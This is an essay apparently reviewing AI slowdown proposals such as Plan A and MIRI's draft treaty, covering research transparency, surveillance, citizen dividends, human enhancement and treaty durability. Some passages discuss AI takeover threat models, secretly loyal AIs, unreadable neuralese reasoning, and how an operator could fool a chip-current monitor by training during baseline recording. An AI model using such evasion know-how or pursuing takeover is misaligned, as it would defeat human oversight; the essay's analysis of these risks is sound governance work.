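Existing checks on power may not work fast enough to stop the company or its government. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of a "surprise seizure of power". An army of autonomous drones might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse. AI could also infer intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information, a capability that current civil liberties law does not anticipate.

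Power could also concentrate without a coup. Astral Codex Ten imagines a company that wins the AI market as Google won search, but ends up with all the income that now goes to workers. In one scenario from the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI takes off during a race. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs, and the scenario scores poorly on how widely the benefits spread.

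A slower pace would let rivals catch up and give legislatures time to write rules that protect their own authority. In the 80,000 Hours interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. The companies are doing the opposite, so the people who build AI gain from it before anyone else can adjust. But a slowdown alone would leave the leading companies with their secrets and most of the chips.

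### Total research transparency

Plan A's answer to the secrets is total research transparency. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, would confine frontier research to special data centres that keep three sets of records:

- A closed database holds the model weights, some of the training data and some technical settings. Nobody can look inside it.
- An internal database holds the code, the prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Researchers on the site can read it, and anyone outside can request material from it.
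- A public database records everything that goes in or out.

Members of the public could also buy compute in these data centres and experiment on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' researchers.

To protect the weights, each site would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and people would bid for a share of that capacity. Copying out the weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would still take only about 12 days using the whole connection. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of decades seems to assume far larger models, or a thief who has to hide the weights in traffic that everyone can read.

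Independent researchers would gain the most, since few people qualified to work on alignment can study the newest models today. Regulators would no longer have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Courts could check whether a regulator was enforcing the rules fairly or punishing companies it disliked. A public record of every step of training would let citizens find out whether a company or government had trained an AI to be secretly loyal to it.

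If all companies published their research, they should also have less to gain from racing. Companies now have a reason to investigate neuralese, efficient AI reasoning that people cannot read, because a rival might do it first. With open publication, a company would see any serious attempt by a rival, could copy the result, and would gain little from going first. But a company could still get ahead with more chips, so publication needs to be combined with a limit on compute or capability.

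Openness could also speed up research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that most advances in AI came from researchers who gave their ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. Publishing a discovery makes it less profitable but lets more people build on it. Publication would slow the field only if the lost profits reduced research more than the sharing increased it, or if governments banned the dangerous techniques it revealed.

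The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* compares three arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, with some parts removed | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors cannot leave the site | 14% |

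On these figures, filtered transparency gives up most of the public scrutiny and still leaks almost half of the progress, because researchers remember what they learned after they leave. Only the strictest arrangement keeps most secrets, and it requires outsiders to trust the auditors. The plan favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. It acknowledges that companies required to publish their safety research might avoid work that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan.

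A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Inspecting data centres would then be no help, and the commenter considers this worse than a leak to a known rival. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearance learn about advanced methods, and would make it a serious crime to pass them on.

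Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he is open to them if the political will appears and someone can reduce that harm. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing knew the algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. The commenter conceded that this would still probably end in disaster, but defended secrecy as a way to delay it. The value of that delay depends on whether such an algorithm exists, which nobody knows.

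For now, the AI Futures Project is asking for much less. As a first step, Lifland proposes that companies report how they divide their compute and that auditors verify the reports. The public would then know how much research a company was doing, but not what it had found.

### The gap between company models and public models

People learn more from using a model than from reading about it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls direct access perhaps the most important form of transparency. The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies includes a limit on how far a company's internal models may get ahead of its public ones. Even *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on LessWrong, supports this.

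A limit measured in months would weaken as research sped up, because each month would bring more progress. Regulators would have to compare what the two sets of models can do, and a company might hide some of its internal model's abilities.

The limit also conflicts with rules that keep dangerous models off the market. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block a model that fails independent tests on cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Astral Codex Ten reports that the government banned Claude Fable in 2026 over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. If a company can keep using a blocked model for its own research, the ban widens the gap.

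If the gap between internal and released models were limited, a company would have to either make its model safe enough to release or stop using it internally. That would slow research when it was most dangerous, but it would also give the company a strong reason to argue that an unsafe model was ready for release.

### What governments could read

The most serious objection to Plan A on grounds of liberty comes from *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which argues that the taps in data centres would let governments read nearly all AI use. Plan A forecasts that the whole economy will run on AI. Someone starting a business would ask an AI for advice, and a candidate for office would plan the campaign with one. The critique compares the taps to giving the government physical access to every file on everyone's computer, and asks whether such universal surveillance has ever been justified.

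Plan A does include *zero data retention*, under which a company keeps no record of what users write. According to the critic, the plan sets these worldwide limits, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Protection | Limit |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 |
| Zero data retention only with some probability | 100 million |
| None | 100 billion |

If the world reached all three limits, only about one chip in a million would offer full protection. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* confirms that only models behind the frontier could run with true zero retention, so people would have to choose between privacy and the best AI. They also could not avoid the monitoring by running a new model on their own machines, because the plan bans new *open-weight models* (models whose weights anyone can download) after 2030.

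Kokotajlo thinks every alternative short of a shutdown would be worse for privacy, because control of frontier AI would be more concentrated. He adds that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights. One of the plan's authors concedes that if the ban were lifted, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but thinks better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

Astral Codex Ten adds that AI companies already watch their users. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company's leaders decided not to. This shows that users have little privacy now, but a company that reads a flagged conversation has less power than a government with access to all of them. A participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that the US government currently has to compel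 a company to hand over conversations, so an official who wanted them without good reason would have to lie to the company. An official with direct access to the hardware would not have to go through the company at all.

Another participant expects competition to help protect privacy. If dozens of companies had equally good models, some would advertise their privacy, and European governments that used a shared AI for state secrets would make sure they couldn't spy on each other. The critic doubts that foreign citizens would get the same protection.

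A more promising answer is to monitor chips in a way that cannot reveal the text they process. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current that a chip draws while it is idle, training a model or running one. A detector trained only on examples of permitted work caught all 188 attempts to hide model training by alternating it with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

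If each chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once. It is harder to deal with an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like, because the detector can then miss hidden training later without any sign of a fault.

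Inspectors also cannot tell from the current whether a user is asking about poems or pathogens. Plan A would keep logs of AI work in dangerous fields, so it needs access to some of the content of that work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes a design that would limit this access. Taps would record the traffic, but inspectors would check only random samples, on computers with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace these inspections.

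Governments might not choose the private version. A participant in the LessWrong discussion argues that for every plan to spread power, there is an otherwise identical plan that gives the power to whoever carries it out, and that companies and governments strong enough to carry out the first would gain more from the second. Plan A without zero data retention is an example of the second kind. One of Plan A's authors replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, is far less bad than one global dictator.

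The reply is right about degrees, but rivalry between governments protects some parts of Plan A much better than others. China would object to a hidden American training run because it would threaten China, but neither government would have much reason to stop the other from reading its own people's conversations. The two governments could even share their research with each other while keeping it from the public. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar worry, that a less idealistic government could ban open weights without making companies publish their algorithms. Equipment that cannot read conversations would be harder to abuse, because a government would have to install something new, and foreign inspectors or local courts might notice.

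### Defences before a dangerous capability spreads

When a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability, only a few companies have it. The cost then falls and the ability spreads. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called the time before it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer" and argued that society should use it to build defences, because nobody can prevent the spread indefinitely.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, the cost falls to a tenth in about two years. Open-weight models can shorten the time society has to prepare much further. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten expected them to match Fable and Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, within 6 to 12 months. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* notes that open weights help prevent concentrated power but require strong defences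 against misuse.

A slowdown does not automatically lengthen the buffer. Suppose the leading company would gain some ability in 12 months and open-weight models would match it nine months later. If a rule delays only the leader, by six months, the buffer shrinks to three months and the ability still becomes public on the same date. If open-weight developers depend on copying the leader, they are delayed by six months too, so defenders keep their nine-month buffer and get six more months to prepare before it begins.

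Months can be enough to repair software. During its six-week training delay, Anthropic fixed thousands of flaws in its own systems. Biological defences take much longer. According to Amodei, a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. He suggests that regulators set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials, and he thinks this might also help with biodefence. Without such reforms, AI could design a treatment for an engineered disease years before doctors could use it.

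### Income and industrial growth

In Plan A, AI takes most jobs within about a decade. The US government limits how much compute and how many robots companies may use, sells permits for them, and pays most of the revenue to adults as a *citizen's dividend*. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes payments of $45,000 per person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 a year in 2033, when the payments start, and $1.6 million in 2035. It explains that the amounts rise with compute production and take extreme falls in prices into account.

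The $45,000 payment would go to about 270 million American adults and cost about $12 trillion a year, more than a third of the US economy in 2026. A $1 million payment would cost about eight times the size of that economy. The dividend therefore depends on the enormous growth in the scenario. If AI took jobs faster than it raised output, people would need help before the permits could pay for it.

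The plan would also send an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults abroad, rising to $10,000 by 2035. It leaves out China because China would have its own boom. An American would then receive about 100 times as much as most people elsewhere, so the plan would spread AI across countries much more evenly than it would spread the income from AI.

Amodei would start with smaller measures, including insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. These could begin before any boom and are partly meant to slow job losses while society works out how people can find meaning and influence without their old jobs. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by whether they give people agency and strengthen democracy, as well as by their effects on welfare.

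Agency matters because people who live on a payment depend on whoever controls it. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes, but both kinds of influence would shrink if only 8% of Americans had jobs. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that citizens would have more control if they owned capital, directly or through a public fund, than if they received a basic income. It also considers giving each citizen legal ownership of some equipment, with a kill switch.

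Public ownership can concentrate power too. According to Saunders in *AIPolitics 20*, Trump told reporters in June 2026 that he was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he called a "partnership with the American people". Whether such stakes concentrated power would depend largely on whether citizens or the president controlled the shares.

Rapid growth could also upset the balance between countries. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. Plan A restricts AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties can monitor, partly to prevent an arms race and partly to stop people from turning medical technology into weapons. Countries also agree to limit growth to one doubling a year. The zones would keep the largest factories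 away from people's homes, but they would put much of the world's new wealth in places that a few governments control.

### Better forecasts and public debate

Voters and officials would have to make many of these decisions about a future unlike anything they know. Plan A relies on AI forecasters to help. Astral Codex Ten describes tools that voters, politicians and journalists use to predict what a policy would do, and hopes that trustworthy AIs could persuade people to adopt good ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes trying an early version from the company FutureSearch, which does lengthy research to answer a precise question, such as whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040.

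A slowdown would give these tools time to build a track record. An AI that forecasts next month's unemployment rate can build one within a year or two, but if it also makes a forecast about colds in 2040, nobody can check that forecast until then. Good short-range forecasts may not show that an AI understands how a new institution would work over decades.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* warns that people may oppose even an accurate tool if the first thing they learn about it is that it contradicts their beliefs. That is a reason to introduce the tools early, before anyone knows which side they will favour. The essay also considers it plausible that AI companies will put nearly all their effort into technical research and little into forecasting. A company that could secretly bias an AI forecaster trusted by millions of voters would have a new way to gain power, so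 the training of these tools needs the same public scrutiny as that of other AIs.

Extra years would be worth more for public debate than for work that AIs can do by themselves, because people would still think at human speed even if AI gave them faster advice. Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez and Cox that AIs might think 100 times as fast as people. He expects a society with AI assistants to change at a speed in between, which would be very fast for people and very slow for the AIs.

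### Whether institutions would use the time

Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that early government measures are at least a year behind AI's progress. The cap on research compute that Larsen and Dean propose might provide about an extra year. That could help legislators finish a law they had already drafted, but it would rarely be enough time to draft and pass a new one.

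Governments can move faster when they want something. Astral Codex Ten notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly introduced rules that require sellers of certain AI chips to check their customers and their customers' customers. The rules were part of an effort to sell chips to China. It is much less clear that a government would act as quickly to limit its own power or to share wealth with people abroad.

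Some problems may be too hard to solve even with several more years. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists dangers that would remain even after AI is aligned, including mass unemployment, a gradual loss of human influence, mistreatment of AIs that can suffer, and serious moral mistakes. It argues that getting even one of these problems wrong could be catastrophic, and that research will not solve them all within a decade because philosophers have made little progress on similar questions in 300 years.

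It still concludes, with doubts, that a pause is the best response. AI companies are working on alignment but mostly ignore these other problems, so the case for a pause is stronger for these problems than for alignment. But most people don't care much about the welfare of AIs or wild animals either, so more time might change little. Human-level AI could help during a pause, though it will probably be worse at philosophy than at AI research. Experts would struggle to train it in philosophy because they disagree about what good philosophy is, such as whether Kant was better than Hume.

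One reader objects that many of these problems are ordinary questions of governance, which people know how to work on. The objection is fair for unemployment, where officials already have policies to try, but weaker for moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. Another reader points out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on such questions, but none has. Lack of time does not explain this, so a slowdown would not fix it unless someone also paid for the work.

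## A halt of decades and the enhancement of human intelligence

Some people expect alignment to be too hard to solve in the few years most slowdown proposals would provide, so they want governments to halt frontier development for decades. Some of them would use the time to make people more intelligent before anyone builds superintelligence.

MIRI's researchers think a long halt is necessary because developers cannot keep learning from their mistakes once AI is powerful enough to take over. Scher and colleagues explain that, until then, researchers can test an alignment method only on weaker systems. The first system strong enough to take over is therefore the first real test of the method, and if the method fails, people may not get a second chance.

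They also consider using AI to solve alignment during a shorter pause, as in Plan A. They think this might work for a developer that is cautious enough, but call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". AIs weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to rely on.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Under MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press every other country to join. The treaty's rules for training depend on how many operations a training run uses.

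| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Developers need no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

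Within 120 days, countries would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s could carry out 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years for 10²⁴, so it would be impractical to break the training limit on unmonitored chips.

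The ban would cover research on better ways to train general AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

To enforce the ban, inspectors could interview AI researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but a few people could use ordinary computers to explore an alternative to machine learning.

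People could keep using existing AI during the halt, so they would give up less, but this depends on existing models being unable to do much AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025. METR estimates that AI help has nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, so governments would now also have to withdraw the newest models or use more intrusive inspections to ensure that they aren't used for AI research.

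The draft comes with a proposal to introduce it in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build trust, because governments are not yet willing to sign it. Arms control has often developed this way. The test ban treaty of 1963, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Chip inspections could also start with the largest data centres and move on to smaller ones within weeks, although this would give governments more time to hide the smaller ones. The early stages would not stop AI from becoming more capable, so the halt could come too late if they last long.

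The authors want the time mainly for alignment research. Before governments lifted the restrictions, the authors would want a long record of success in that field, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders could also insist on solutions to problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

### Plan S

The AI Futures Project calls shutting down frontier development Plan S. MIRI's draft is a detailed version of this idea, but the version the AI Futures Project prefers could involve a much shorter halt. *Executive summary*, a condensed guide to Plan A that quotes its authors, describes how companies would stop making frontier AI more capable, then resume once the world had spent several years planning a safe way forward.

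Plan A's authors would prefer Plan S if they expected the deal to last and thought more capable AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use for it. They chose Plan A because they think even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. They are not certain about this, and one of them wrote, under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that Plan S might even be better.

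Nate Soares of MIRI expects Plan A to fail because people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says the AIs' honest advice would probably be to back off from superintelligence altogether, and he doubts people would listen. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes "has a shot".

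### How people might become more intelligent

A long halt is more attractive if it lets people do something they could not do in ten years. Several commenters on the announcement would use it to enhance human intelligence. One says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, considers enhancing adults the most important work to do after a pause. The forecasts below come mostly from supporters of enhancement, some of whom work on it, so they may be too hopeful.

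*Embryo selection.* After in vitro fertilisation, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and score it on genetic variants associated with intelligence. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score, the average gain in IQ is roughly

*i* × *r* × *s*.

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo is typically above the embryos' average, *r* is the correlation between the scores and the real genetic differences among siblings, and *s* is the size of those differences in IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, and half of that variation occurs among siblings, *s* is 15 × √0.25, or 7.5 points.

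| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a weak score (*r* = 0.3) | Gain with a perfect score (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 3 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7 points | 24 points |

One commenter thinks that, in the first generation, genetic methods are very likely to be able to raise IQ by two standard deviations, or 30 points, and pretty likely to be able to raise it by three to six standard deviations. On these assumptions, one round of choosing among embryos could not produce gains this large, even if the genetic score used to choose them predicted IQ perfectly.

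Larger gains would probably require *germline engineering*, changing the DNA that a child inherits, for example by editing an embryo. Another commenter, kman, thinks this is quite likely to work within the next couple of decades. The main scientific doubt is whether the effects of many variants still add up when one person has them all. Only about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above average in intelligence, so researchers have almost no natural examples to study.

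Editing the genes of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Kman helped write a well-known essay arguing that this might be possible, but now calls that essay far too optimistic. Researchers would need major breakthroughs in editing genes and in getting the edits into the brain. Even then, many genes that affect IQ may have most of their effect in childhood, before the brain prunes long connections and fixes many others in place.

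A brain interface might link several people's brains, improve connections between distant parts of one brain, or do calculations that neurons do badly. The commenter who lists these ideas calls them all quite speculative. Kokotajlo does not expect brain interfaces to raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations, and says he would probably have written a different scenario if he did.

In emulation, researchers would scan a person's brain and run a working copy on a computer. The copy could think much faster than the original. One commenter argues that researchers also have to reproduce how the neurons behave, so mapping the brain's connections is not the main obstacle. The same commenter considers emulation much riskier than most other forms of enhancement.

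Nobody in the discussion gives a date for gene editing in adults, brain interfaces or brain emulation. Germline engineering is easier to estimate. If it takes 10–20 years to develop and the first children start doing research at 25, they could begin work on alignment in 35–45 years. AI could speed up the laboratory work, and one commenter thinks ten years with powerful AI would give a good chance of a breakthrough in one of these fields. But a halt would leave biologists with today's AI models, and AI could not make the children grow up faster.

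### Whether enhanced people would be safer

A critic asked Kokotajlo why Plan S did not include enhancement. He replied that enhancement was one of several ways the world could become better prepared for superintelligence. Public debate could improve, for example, or lie detectors could become common. Enhancement could also make matters worse. Very intelligent children might grow up to race towards superintelligence faster than anyone does today. Early brain implants might make people slightly insane, and a million users might try to build superintelligence in their basements.

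The critic thought most of Kokotajlo's alternatives were much weaker than enhancement. If everyone's IQ were three standard deviations lower, people would probably never notice the danger of superintelligence, even if they somehow managed to build it. People might find solutions that nobody can imagine now if everyone's IQ were three standard deviations higher. In a world of eight billion people, that increase would raise the number with an IQ above 160 from about 250,000 to 1.3 billion.

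The critic conceded that some enhanced people might want to race, but said most would probably want to stop those who did. Enhanced people might also find ways to delay superintelligence for longer, or decide to emulate some wise people instead of building it from scratch. The critic suspects the real disagreement is about alignment, which may be as far beyond present understanding as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. For someone who believes alignment is that hard, enhancement is what people would do differently with the extra time.

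Kokotajlo had assumed that only a small group would be enhanced. He agreed that raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations would be a much bigger change, but thought it almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even with a ban on AI. Most people would probably have to see a first generation of enhanced children grow up before they wanted the same for their own. He also pointed out that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already highly intelligent, so a modest rise in IQ might produce more people who want to build superintelligence.

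If a few hundred people are critical to frontier AI, a few hundred exceptional researchers might also be enough to transform alignment, without the long wait for mass adoption of enhancement. But relying on a small enhanced group makes Kokotajlo's other objection more serious, because the group could race while everyone else lacked the ability to judge or stop it. Governments would have to make sure that the group worked on safety, and start the programme decades before they knew whether it had succeeded.

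### Why a halt may not last

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because agreements weaken over time, hidden projects make progress, and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build.

*Agreements decay.* Alexander's examples are the START treaties and the Iran nuclear deal. The table adds some other well-known arms-control agreements.

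| Agreement | What it limits or limited | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large warships | 1923–1936 | 13 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | Since 1970 | 56 so far |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Missile defences | 1972–2002 | 30 |
| INF Treaty | Intermediate-range missiles | 1988–2019 | 31 |
| START I and New START | Long-range nuclear weapons | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 | 30 |
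| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 2016 until the US withdrew in 2018 | 2 |

New START was already failing before it expired, since Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine.

If the yearly risk of collapse stayed constant, a halt with an even chance of lasting 30 years would have a 40% chance of lasting the 40 years or so that a first generation of enhanced researchers would need. If the halt had an even chance of lasting only ten years, as Plan A seems to expect, its chance of reaching 40 would be about 6%.

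The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer than the others in the table, but it did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so a halt would have to work better than the treaty has.

*Hidden projects make progress.* According to Plan A, a hidden project would need a decade or more to reach an intelligence explosion. A 40-year halt would give it several times that long, though it would have to replace its chips as they wore out. One Plan A author imagines that in 2040, after a shutdown, governments are still arguing about how to restart AI safely, while a hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

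A commenter who favours a shutdown doubts that anyone would attempt a hidden AI project, because governments that had given up AI would be afraid of it. The commenter puts the chance that spies would find such a project at over 70%, and thinks other countries would then probably bomb it. But that leaves a chance of up to 30% that the project escapes detection, which is high if one success is enough to cause a catastrophe.

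*Dangerous AI becomes cheaper.* Alexander thinks governments could, with little sacrifice, slow the improvements in chips and algorithms that would eventually let a university build dangerous AI, but that stopping those improvements might require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy.

The table shows how much depends on the research ban. It assumes that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train with today's algorithms, which is 1,000 times what 16 H100s can do in two years. MIRI's draft leaves groups of chips up to that size unmonitored. The table also assumes that chips stop improving and that algorithms would normally become three times as efficient each year.

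| Speed of algorithmic progress under the ban | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| Normal | 6 |
| Half | 13 |
| A quarter | 25 |
| A tenth | 63 |

To keep small groups of chips safe for 40 years, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress to about a sixth of its normal speed. The commenter who imagined regulators struggling with an Indian company's paper doubted that regulators could do more than halve that speed. The task would be much easier if algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year on small models, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because the limit would then last 17 years without any ban. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training about seven times as efficient, which equals about two years of normal progress.

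### Dismantling the chip industry

Governments could make a halt last longer by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against destruction because they think that inspectors can track chips and that people benefit from existing AI. But their draft would let the United States and China cap yearly chip production, so that factories could replace old chips without building up a large reserve.

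A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers destroying the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, because governments are better at controlling machines than ideas. These machines print tiny circuits with light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The commenter would also destroy the equipment for making the machines and disperse the teams that know how to build them.

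China's attempt to build its own machine gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. Another commenter dates the effort from about 2019 and cites a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in 2025. The government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, which would be about nine years after the effort began, with state support and access to parts of the existing supply chain. After a global shutdown, the supply chain would be gone too, but countries might rebuild faster because they would already know that the design works.

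A stricter version would also shut down the older lithography machines used for less advanced chips. The commenter who suggests it thinks this would return new computers to roughly 2005 levels. The shutdown would make cheap AI hardware much harder to obtain, but it would affect every industry that uses computers, so the commenter expects it to be politically much harder than a ban on AI alone.

Even the narrower version would probably cause a stock market crash. The commenter who proposed it initially guessed that the losses would be at most twice those under Plan A. Someone replied that investors would lose much more if rapid growth were delayed by a century instead of a decade. The commenter accepted this but still expected Plan A's announcement to cause an initial crash 30–50% as large, because investors would not know whether its temporary pause would end.

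This commenter would be content to wait 100 years. Europe has become far more peaceful and democratic since 1926, and if the great powers of 2126 get on as well as France and Germany do now, they could restart AI development much more safely. The commenter concedes that the argument is weaker if the world stops improving or the halt ends too soon for the improvement to matter. Another participant objects that if the halt ends early, a world that has neither developed AI further nor used it heavily will have gained much less from the time than it would under Plan A.

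## Who decides what is allowed and when the slowdown ends

Whether a slowdown lasts for months or decades, people will disagree about which research is too dangerous and whether the restrictions can end. Few proposals say who would settle these disagreements. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents attack supporters for things those supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that pacing would not bring. Plan A describes its audits and data centres in far more detail than other proposals, but its critics still find a gap where governments must make a joint decision.

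### A quarrel in 2031

Plan A includes an example of such a decision, which *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes at length. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in *continual learning*, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly little data. The technique would be worth a lot of money. But regulators judge a model by studying it before release, and that stops working if the model can learn new abilities afterwards. The published results would also help any covert project.

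In the story, research is public, so companies and nonprofits worldwide notice the results and start to argue about them. China's regulators think the technique is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Countries in the story generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's view "weighted by bargaining clout".

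Plan A explains how governments would watch each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's data centres, but it has no procedure for settling disputes short of that. The critic calls this half of a deal. International agreements usually try to replace contests of strength with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do.

Governments might refuse to sign just because Plan A would give a rival a definite power to cripple their economy, while the danger that the rival's AI will overpower them is vague and uncertain. The rival might also use this power for reasons unrelated to AI. China could decide that it would gain if both countries lost their chips, because its economy depends on them less, or it could fear that an unstable American president would start the destruction on a whim. Radar stations can detect a nuclear missile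 launch, but experts would have to judge whether a new training method is about to cause an intelligence explosion, and they would probably disagree.

The critic also doubts that the gap in Plan A would be easy to fill, because a procedure that suits the United States would tend not to suit China. If only those two countries vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

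Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks open research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to muddle through each dispute.

He is right about the quarrel. Without a deal, the Chinese company could develop continual learning in secret, and American officials might not find out until the models were in use. Under Plan A, the two leaders argue before anyone has built a dangerous model. But he assumes that both governments have already signed. A government that is still deciding needs to know what happens if neither side gives way, and Plan A doesn't specify this. The objection is therefore better evidence that the deal is hard to reach than that it would be useless.

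A formal procedure might not help much against a great power that dislikes the result. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. Rivals have also handled disputes with much simpler procedures. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a commission in which their officials could raise complaints in private, with no judge and no vote. In 1983, the United States complained about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government took until 1989 to admit that the radar broke the treaty and agree to dismantle it, which would be too slow for a dispute over continual learning.

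Governments could leave the final decision on a disputed technique to bargaining but settle in advance whether companies may use it until both governments agree otherwise. Either government could then keep that default in place by refusing to change it. In Plan A's example, the president has to talk Xi into a ban, which suggests that the technique is allowed by default. If it had been banned by default, the Chinese company would have had to wait while the leaders argued, and China would have had to offer something in return for permission. Neither default requires a tie-breaking vote, so this part of the gap looks easier to fill than the critic suggests.

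### The people who interpret the evidence

An inspection system can't make the officials who rely on it honest or give them good judgement. If monitoring equipment shows that a data centre used more chips than its owner declared, an official has to decide whether this was an accounting error or part of a covert project. Other officials have to decide whether a safety case is sound or whether the company has only convinced itself that it is.

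Plan A describes several failures in which the monitoring works, but regulators are too deferential to the companies they oversee, or officials who want to succeed approve safety cases that understate the risk. In another, a leader decides it is time to race ahead and dares the world to stop him. The threat of destruction gives a government a reason not to cheat deliberately, but it does much less to stop an official from sincerely reading an ambiguous warning in the most convenient way.

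The attack on Hugging Face raised this problem in a small way, because OpenAI, the company that might have had to pause, also had to say whether the incident had crossed its threshold for pausing.

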